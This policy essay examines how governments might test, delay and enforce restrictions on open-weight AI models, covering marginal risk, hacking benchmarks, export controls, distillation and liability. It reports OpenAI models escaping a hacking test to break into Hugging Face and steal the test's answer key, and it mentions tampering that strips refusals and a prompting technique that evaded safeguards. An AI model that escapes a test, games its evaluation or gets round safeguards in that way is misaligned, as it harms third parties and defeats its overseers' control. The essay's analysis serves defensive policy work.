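The regulator then has to decide how much room for error to leave. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, since outsiders can make an open model more dangerous after release. That makes sense if the regulator has tested only the released version. If it already has worst-case results, a much lower threshold would count the same danger twice, so the margin should cover only attacks the testers missed, better tools in future and the fact that a released model can't be recalled.

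The margin should also depend on how well society could cope with an attack. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, the company that released the open-weight model Inkling, argues that developers should judge both the model and society's readiness for it. For example, a model that finds flaws in common software would be less dangerous once most companies had fixed them. A regulator could therefore delay publication of the weights while defenders prepared, without banning it permanently.

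Full worst-case testing is too expensive to do for every release. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and hiring people to prepare biology data and judge the answers adds to the cost. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those at the same level, and a simplified evaluation for those well behind. A small laboratory adapting an older model would then face little extra work unless a screening test found something unusual.

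Tse and colleagues suggest staged or restricted access for a powerful model whose test results are uncertain. The regulator could then wait to decide on publishing the weights until vetted researchers had tried to modify the model.

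## How much danger an open release adds

A test can show that a model helps with hacking, but publishing its weights adds little danger if attackers already have something just as good. Researchers call the extra danger the marginal risk of a release. There is now enough evidence to estimate it roughly for hacking, but much less evidence for biology.

### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, based on the way computer security experts analyse threats. A researcher goes through them separately for each kind of misuse:

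1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Work out how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the danger, compared with older technology or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models.
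6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and concluded that the marginal risk was low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could run the same tools and protect their systems in layers, so that one flaw wasn't enough for an attack to succeed. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot misuse, because looking for flaws is a normal part of security work.

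The same method led to the opposite conclusion for faked sexual images of real people. Open image models had already caused clear harm, people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and many ran on a phone.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six didn't show that open models had increased the risk of misuse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

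The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the danger against the benefits or cover threats nobody has thought of. The result also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. An open model might add a great deal of danger compared with a web search, but almost none compared with an open model released a month earlier.

### Findings from 2023 and 2024

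A 2023 Stanford policy brief had already used the idea of marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that the brief mainly advised comparing open models with closed ones or with existing technology. The brief found no evidence that would justify restricting open models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and left open the possibility of later restrictions.

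These were reasonable conclusions at the time, but they depended on what models could then do. Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The last assumption now looks doubtful. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing in 2023, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

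### The method applied to Firefox security fixes

When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the new code can become public before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, identify the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Suppose the attacker is a criminal group with some money but no expert staff.

Before AI, few people had the skill to turn security fixes into attacks. Anthropic found that its closed model, Mythos Preview, largely removed that limit. The model built eight working attacks by itself from 18 recent Firefox security fixes. It built another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without the source code. The existing defences are installing updates promptly, the browser's own layers of protection and, for closed models, the developer's filters and account checks.

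Open models can now do some of this work too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes that users had not yet received into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A criminal group that Anthropic's controls would keep from using Mythos Preview would gain a real capability from such a model. An intelligence agency with its own experts would gain less, probably mostly time.

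Mozilla could reduce this danger by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and sending out the update. It has also used Mythos Preview to look for flaws itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model searched more thoroughly than older automated methods for ways out of the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. But it failed to get around several defences, including a design change Mozilla had made to stop a whole family of attacks.

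How well criminals would do is still uncertain, because they would have to lure victims to a web page, avoid detection and find a way to profit. But the 2024 conclusion that the marginal risk was low probably no longer holds for this threat.

### How far open models trail closed ones

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It ran shorter tests covering 70 tasks and tested models on simulated company networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model at almost the same level.

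| Estimate | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open models since January | 4 months on average |
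| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The gap in general ability was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The estimates use different tests, so the October figure doesn't prove that the gap in hacking ability has widened since July.

Open models seem to do worst in long operations. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that the best closed models were clearly better than K3 at recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a successful attack, although K3 had begun to solve long scenarios that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025.

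A developer's chosen benchmarks can make the gap look smaller. Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was better than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026), but Epoch AI's combined measure put the model six to seven months behind. Z.AI had also placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on a private CAISI programming test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. The private result is more trustworthy because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

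All these figures describe the past. *How far behind are open models* describes the usual method, which is to wait until an open model reaches a given level and then count back to the first closed model that did. This method can't show how long open models will take to match an ability they don't yet have. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will catch up with the April jump.

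The danger an open release adds depends on the model's price as well as its ability. A long attack attempt on one of UK AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network.

### Why a short gap cuts both ways

If open models quickly catch up with closed ones and with each other, a single release adds little lasting danger. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and the more capable Kimi K3 was available for download 41 days later. Keeping GLM-5.2 private would have denied attackers its abilities for about six weeks. Many criminals also use closed models. Transmit Security cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, probably because it is easy to use and needs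 no special hardware.

A short gap also leaves defenders little time. UK AISI calls the months before an open model catches up "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws first. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give security firms this access. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days, which researchers had probably found with AI. After a flaw is disclosed, everyone who runs the software still has to install the fix. Four to seven months may be enough for a browser, but a hospital with old equipment could easily need longer.

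A regulator could rightly conclude that blocking one model would achieve little and still want a delay for every frontier developer. A common delay of three months would give defenders up to three more months to install fixes. Because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, Z.AI held back the model's weights, but only for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the model's arrival lent credibility to both sides of the debate. The delay shows that a company can publish weights and still take precautions, but also that Z.AI thought immediate release was too risky.

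According to Lawfare, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) believe that powerful AI hacking tools can no longer be limited to well-meaning users. If they are right, preparation is more urgent, but delaying attackers' access could still give defenders time to catch up.

### Documented misuse

The best-documented case is an attack on Taiwan's government. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reported that suspected Chinese hackers used open-source AI models to carry it out. Researchers at the Israeli security company Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation, which show that separate AI agents worked on different targets and methods. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the attackers reached a government email system and several technology suppliers. Dream thinks the operator was a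 Chinese speaker but hasn't linked the attack to a state.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they started giving routine work to AI. OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that DeepSeek's models are popular with these groups, although TeamT5 couldn't always identify which model they used. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Those discussions show interest, but not that any attack succeeded.

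Broader reports describe less dramatic changes. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in early 2026 that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers gain abilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Recorded Future (2026) studied malicious software from the first half of the year and found that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods, with little fully autonomous activity. Neither report covers the period after the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

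This evidence shows that attackers use open models, but not how many attacks they would have carried out without them. The Taiwan group might have used a closed model, hired more people or given up. Attackers probably also use open models more than the record shows. OpenAI can find hackers in its own logs and ban them, but investigators learned about the Taiwan operation's tools from files they recovered.

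### Attack and defence in the Hugging Face intrusion

Both sides cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped a hacking test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were trying to get the answer key to that test. They uploaded a dataset that ran commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, then used stolen login details to reach a database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose models were responsible, describes more than 17,000 recorded events over a weekend.

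After the closed models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face's staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. They advise other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. They added that they were not arguing against safeguards on closed models.

GLM-5.2 clearly helped. Running it on Hugging Face's own servers also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company, which would not have been possible even with a less restricted closed service. But GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the most capable models to be open. A regulator could allow the open release of models at GLM-5.2's level and still refuse it for a much more capable one. Many victims would also lack the servers and expertise that Hugging Face had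 for running a large model.

Uren sees the same incident as a warning. OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their full ability, and anyone can do the same to an open model. Uren expects open models to be able to hack like this soon. If they trail closed models by UK AISI's four to seven months, they would reach that point between November 2026 and February 2027. It could take longer, because one of OpenAI's two models was more capable than any it had released. Restricting open weights wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because both models were closed.

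Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits a company like Mozilla, which can send one fix to all its users. It works less well for organisations that are slow to install fixes, and attackers can choose to target those organisations.

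Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company used a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models. A US ban on Chinese weights could have made that defensive use unlawful without making the attack any harder.

### Amodei's argument about biology

The difference in speed between attack and defence could be far greater in biology. Amodei's fear that a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon depends partly on how long a defence takes. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A software company can copy a fix at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. Even if a model helped both sides equally with the science, the attacker would probably be ready first.

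That is a convincing account of what would happen if an open model had this ability, but it doesn't show that any model does. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people little more access to dangerous biological information than the internet did, and thought that information might not be the main obstacle. Models have improved a great deal since then. A UK AISI report found that they now do better than experts with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Someone would still have to do the physical work, and good advice may not make up for a lack of practice.

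There is less evidence about open models in particular. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. But it didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer could count as a dangerous one. UK AISI's figure of four to seven months doesn't apply to biology, because its tests covered only hacking.

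Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, there is little evidence that an open release adds biological risk, but that risk would be extremely hard to defend against. This difficulty is a reason to require less proof before delaying a model that does well on biology tests than before delaying one that is good at hacking.

### Measurements that would move each side

Better measurements could narrow the dispute. Tests of biological help would have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms.

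| Measurement | Result that would support a release rule | Result that would support free release |
|---|---|---|
| Success at the same task by people using an open model without safeguards, a closed model as sold, or only the web | The open-model group does much better than both others | The open-model group does no better than the closed-model group |
| What attackers do after a closed service bans them | They switch to open models and succeed as often as before | They stop, or do as well with other tools |
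| Time an open model needs to turn a published fix into an attack, compared with the time most users take to update | Attacks are ready well before most users update | Most users update first |
| Gap between open and closed models on private biology tests | Open models approach a dangerous level before defences are ready | Open models stay well below that level |
| Defenders' results with open models, compared with vetted access to closed ones | Vetted access works as well and reaches small organisations | Many defenders can do the work only with open models |

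Mozilla and other software companies could supply the update times fairly easily. Closed developers know which accounts they have banned, but they would need help from police and security firms to learn what those users did next. The biology trials would be the slowest and most expensive, because people would have to do real laboratory work.

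## Whether an approval rule can be enforced once weights are copied

Even if better measurements showed that a model was too dangerous to publish, a government would still need a way to act on that finding. What it can do depends on whether it wants to stop a developer from publishing a model, slow the spread of one that is already out, or keep lawful businesses from using one. People often conflate these aims, but a rule that keeps a bank from using a Chinese model doesn't stop a criminal from downloading it, and a law that stops an American laboratory from publishing weights doesn't bind a laboratory in Beijing.

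Kimi K3 is a useful case to follow, because it came close to the best closed models and its developer is outside US jurisdiction.

### Kimi K3 from announcement to download

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, dates Moonshot's announcement of K3 to July 16 and the release of the weights to July 27. A government could still have prevented the release during those eleven days, but only China had direct authority over Moonshot. The US had authority over Hugging Face, the American site where Moonshot had posted a countdown to the release, so the US government knew when and where the weights would appear. Even if it had ordered Hugging Face not to carry K3 and the courts had allowed the order, Moonshot could have posted the weights on a Chinese site.

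The Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Downloading them takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, so a deletion order issued the morning after release would come too late to reach every copy.

| Point of control | Who has jurisdiction | What an order could achieve | What it could not achieve after the first downloads |
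|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, the developer | China directly; the US through sanctions and trade restrictions | China could have kept the weights private; US penalties could make the next model harder to build | Recall K3 |
| Hugging Face, the hosting site | The US, and other countries where it does business | Remove the official file and obvious copies | Delete copies on users' machines |
| Mirrors, meaning other sites and file-sharing networks | The country where each operator is, if anyone can find the operator | Remove known copies one at a time | Keep up with new and renamed copies |
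| Cloud providers | The countries where they have offices and data centres | End the sale of access to K3; require checks on people who rent chips | Control private servers, or providers in countries that don't cooperate |
| Chips | The US and the few other countries that supply advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Limit new hardware for running K3 or training its successor | Disable chips already in use |
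| Business users | The country where each business operates | Make lawful companies switch to another model | Stop people who are willing to break the law |

Mirrors are hard to police partly because a simple search for copies will miss altered versions. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but fine-tuning or compressing the model changes the hash. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warned in a November report on Chinese models that people can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

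After K3's launch, the Trump administration considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that companies generally need a licence to supply with US technology. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. A listing may make it harder for a company to get chips, but it doesn't stop the company from publishing a model.

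Sanctions on Moonshot could do more to slow K3's spread because the model's licence, Sharma reports, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. If the Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, a large US host couldn't make that agreement and would have to drop K3 or break the licence. The administration was also considering an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Either measure could remove K3 from the big American services without affecting private copies.

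### Why the size of a model matters

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a 1.56-terabyte file uses about 4.5 bits for each one. Holding the whole model in fast memory takes at least 12 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each (1,560 ÷ 141 ≈ 11.1), and in practice probably two eight-chip servers. At $4 per chip-hour, renting both servers costs $64 an hour, or about $47,000 for a month of continuous use.

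A criminal group could easily afford to rent that for an afternoon, so cloud providers are an important point of control for a model like K3. Providers that sell answers from K3 can look for signs of an attack. A company that only rents out chips knows who is paying and for how long, but usually not which model the customer is running. The Commerce Department once proposed rules requiring US cloud providers to report on foreign customers who train large models. The rules never took effect, and they would not have covered customers who only wanted to run a finished model.

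With a small model, this point of control disappears. In November 2026, Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a laptop. At 4.5 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 15 gigabytes. It can run without an internet connection and without any host or cloud company knowing. If a small model had a dangerous ability, a government would have to stop the first release, because it would have almost no way to slow the model's spread afterwards.

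Small models are usually less capable, which makes this problem less pressing. But someone with K3's weights can distil the model into a smaller one or compress it further, with some loss of ability, and hardware also improves. Limits on hosting can therefore delay widespread use of a large model after its release, though probably for less time with each generation of chips.

### How the US withdrew and restored Fable 5

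The June 2026 order against Anthropic worked because everyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to go through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export the models to any foreign person, inside or outside the US. The order covered foreigners in the US because American export law can treat giving them technology as an export. It did not formally ban the models, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

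Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **June 9:** Anthropic released both models. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted partners.
- **June 12:** The licence requirement took effect, and Anthropic shut off access.
- **June 26:** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
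- **June 30:** The government lifted the controls on both models.
- **July 1:** Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 around the world.

In the letter that ended the requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for exports, re-exports or transfers within a country, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

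Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Anthropic used the 18 days to train a new filter to catch it. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Every user got the filter when access came back.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the House committees' figures, which show that tampering costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Z.AI's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. A better safeguard in the official release would have been just as exposed to this kind of tampering.

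The Fable order also shows that even a complete shutdown of one model may leave the same ability available in others. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. The shutdown would have made more sense if no other available model could do what Fable did.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce can treat remote access to a model as an export, it could claim authority over many other cloud services used by foreigners. That authority would give Commerce more control over closed models and hosted services,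 but wouldn't help it find a copy of K3 on a private server.

### Export controls on weights

The US had already tried a more general rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how, on January 13, 2025, the Biden administration published export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The rule exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, before its main requirements took effect.

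The exclusion for published weights was practical, since a licence can't control something that anyone can download. It also had the odd result that an American company would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model's weights to one customer in a restricted country, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing them to the whole world. A government that wanted to use export law to stop a first release would have to treat publication itself as an export. That would amount to requiring a licence to publish, which raises free-speech problems in the US.

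Even then, the rule would stop only releases within American control. Export law limits what leaves a country, and K3 was coming from China. To keep K3 out, the US would need sanctions, import restrictions or rules for American hosts and users.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at the right chokepoints. For Moonshot's K3, these might include the chips that Moonshot needs for its next model, the data centres that serve K3 to large numbers of people, and the American closed models that Moonshot might distil. Controls at these points would not affect anyone who already has K3 and enough hardware to run it.

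### Controls on chips

Chip controls can slow the training of a new open model, which may delay its first release, and can limit how many people can run a large one afterwards. The case for them is that China still can't make everything it needs. The House Select Committee on China concluded in 2026 that China couldn't field a competitive AI industry without Western supplies. It listed imported chipmaking equipment and memory, abilities copied from American models, and restricted US chips that Chinese companies use through cloud services in other countries.

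A Chinese laboratory can use a chip in a third country without importing it, which weakens the export controls. Smuggling weakens them too. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports the House committee's finding that China uses "sophisticated smuggling networks". US policy has also been inconsistent. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that Washington approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip in December.

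A Lawfare article calls chip controls a cautionary tale, because China's models moved closer to the American frontier during three years of tightening restrictions. The controls didn't preserve a wide American lead, though the gap might have closed even faster without them. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, thinks China's open ecosystem helps its companies work close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". If so, open weights partly make up for the shortage of chips, because one laboratory can build on another's model without paying to train one from scratch.

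Export controls on chips may also become less useful for limiting who can run a model. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released its latest model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware on the first day. Those chips could make hosting in China less dependent on US supplies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will find a way around any single point of control, and recommends layers of controls instead, including compute thresholds and controls on access to running models.

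For an approval rule, then, chip controls are best seen as a way to gain time for defenders to prepare.

### Distillation as a way around controls

Distillation could weaken an approval rule even if every American laboratory obeyed it. Suppose the US decided that a model was too dangerous for open release and allowed its developer to offer it only through a closed service. A foreign laboratory could open thousands of accounts, distil the model and publish the weights of its own version.

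According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI assessed in September that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns, probably with their government's knowledge. The committees say that developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, which make one customer look like many unrelated ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distill US models on a large scale.

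How much distillation contributed to K3 is less clear. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who wrote that K3's performance couldn't "be explained away by distillation". Ball's view is notable because OpenAI would benefit from a crackdown. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that people overstate distillation's importance and that changes in how laboratories train models are reducing it. If they are right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese developers somewhat but wouldn't stop them from developing a dangerous capability themselves.

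Closed developers can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, limit how much each customer can extract and share warnings with one another. The government can add penalties. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* describes a bill, H.R. 8283, that would have the government identify and sanction companies that improperly copy the outputs of American models. Sanctions might deter a company that sells services abroad, but they would matter less to one whose customers and suppliers are mostly in China.

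Laboratories can also get useful training data legally. The House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. A law against distillation wouldn't stop those sales. It also wouldn't affect K3, because punishing Moonshot for how it trained the model would leave the published weights unchanged.

### Banning businesses from using Chinese models

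The House committees were more concerned with American companies' dependence on Chinese models than with the models' first release. They spent seven months examining how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the Chinese models. The parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed don't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

The committees' evidence shows how hard a ban would be to enforce. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. An inspector therefore wouldn't find the models by looking through invoices. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and this became public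 only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

To make such use visible, the committees want a standard for recording a model's origin, along with an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Honest companies could then check what their suppliers had used. A supplier could still leave a model off the list to hide its origin, though it would risk losing customers or facing a fraud case if someone found out.

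Moving away from Chinese models may be easier for large companies than the startups' warnings suggested. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000. It told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately. A startup with little money and a product built around one Chinese model would probably find switching harder.

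Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the US, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. They have other concerns that a local server doesn't remove. For example, research found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. These concerns are reasons to test a model carefully before using it for important work, but they don't justify a ban that treats every use as equally dangerous, since summarising support calls carries far less risk than controlling a power station.

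As Amodei pointed out, such a ban would do little against attackers. The committees describe a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker could have used that tool even if every bank in South Korea had stopped using Chinese models.

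### Limits on government purchasing

The committees' proposals are narrower than a general ban. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with a few waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) lists these among 12 recommendations, which also include building up American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill with a similar purpose, which was advancing in Congress in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

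Purchasing rules are much easier to enforce than a ban on downloads, because the government is the customer. It can require contractors to disclose their models, and it can inspect their systems and refuse to pay them. Sharma points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works this way. In December 2025, for instance, the annual defence bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

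These rules can protect government data, but they can't enforce an approval rule for the public, since anyone outside the contract can keep using the model. The government would also have to decide how the rules apply to products built on Chinese models, and the law would have to state this clearly. For example, if a contractor uses Cursor to write code, a ban on Chinese models might cover the Composer model inside Cursor even though an American company sells it.

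The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set aside about $5 billion to remove and replace it. Sharma points out that the comparison fails for the weights themselves, because nobody can remove every copy of a downloaded file. It applies better to the other things a business needs to use the models. A business with a permanent copy of K3 may still depend on Moonshot for the next version, and on software and engineers suited to Moonshot's models.

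### China's own limits on releases

That dependence gives Beijing a point of control that Washington lacks. Uren reported in July 2026 that China was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including new open-weight models. Sharma and the House committees also mention reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its most advanced models. China could order a Chinese developer such as Moonshot to keep a model private before anyone outside the company had the weights, which would be the most direct way to stop a first release.

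China has reasons to restrict open-weight releases. Uren thinks its government is too concerned with control to stay comfortable for long with companies giving everyone powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove. Attackers could use those models against Chinese banks and hospitals as well as American ones. Beijing might also want to keep its best technology for its own companies.

But publishing weights has served China well. Its State Council, the country's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Zixuan Li, Z.AI's director of product, has said that the company currently needs openness to get people to use its models. Restricting releases would put some of that influence at risk. Any Chinese restriction might therefore cover only a few frontier models and let companies keep publishing slightly weaker ones.

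Even without a ban from Washington, American businesses might never get K3's successor, as the startups feared, though they would keep K3 itself. The effect on safety would depend on what China did with the models it held back. If it tested them for dangerous abilities and released the safe ones, the restriction would resemble an approval rule. If it held them back only for commercial advantage, it might keep a harmless model private and release a dangerous one that it thought would win customers.

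### Agreement on testing

The US and China can each stop releases by their own developers but not by the other's, which is why Amodei thinks testing has to be global. An agreement would let each government use the one power that clearly works, its authority over its own developers before release.

In July 2026, British and American testers used the version of K3 on Moonshot's own service but had no power to delay the release of its weights. An agreement might require Moonshot to give the weights to a testing body that both governments trusted, perhaps in China to protect the company's secrets. Testers would fine-tune the model and compare the results with a danger threshold agreed beforehand. If K3 crossed that threshold, the Chinese government would be responsible for keeping the weights private.

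Governments could fairly easily tell whether other countries kept their promises, because publishing weights is a public act. They would quickly notice an untested model whose developer claimed it was near the frontier. Weapons agreements, by contrast, often depend on finding things that a country wants to hide. But a breach would be irreversible, and governments could impose penalties only after people had copied the model. Governments would also need to agree on what happens if someone steals the weights of a model that failed testing, since a thief would not submit it for approval.

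Getting China to join an agreement would be harder while the US was using the debate over open-weight models to restrict Chinese competitors. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons protects both countries. Sanctions over distillation and limits on government purchasing protect American companies, data or leverage, even if they also serve other purposes. If the US put all of these measures in one agreement, China could reasonably suspect that a failed safety test was a trade barrier. A narrow agreement on biological weapons, with the same danger threshold for American and Chinese models, would be easier for both governments to defend.

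The agreement would also have to include every other country with a frontier developer, because a developer in any country outside it could release weights to everyone. Few laboratories can train frontier models now, so the first agreement could include only a few countries. As training gets cheaper, more countries will need to join.

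## Who is responsible for a modified copy

A law can make someone answer for the harm a copy of a published model does, even though no government can recall every copy. Deciding who should answer is harder when somebody has altered the copy. Suppose a developer publishes a capable model, and a programmer fine-tunes it to stop refusing requests and posts the result on a hosting site. A software company builds that version into a tool for finding security flaws, and one of its customers uses the tool to break into a hospital's computers. The customer has committed a crime, but the law might also hold the developer, the programmer, the hosting site or the software company responsible, or divide responsibility among them.

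### The case for and against each party

The original developer usually has the most money and expertise, and only it could have prevented every altered copy, by keeping the weights private. It also knows that people will remove the model's refusals, because they have done so with earlier models. If it is never held responsible for the results, it has less reason to test for them.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) objected in a letter to a California senator that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The comparison works for ordinary crimes, but less well for a model that gives a criminal an ability he lacked. A more practical objection is that developers might stop publishing weights if they had to answer for everything strangers did with them. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*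 reported that opponents of the California bill feared that Meta, whose models many startups relied on, might do this.

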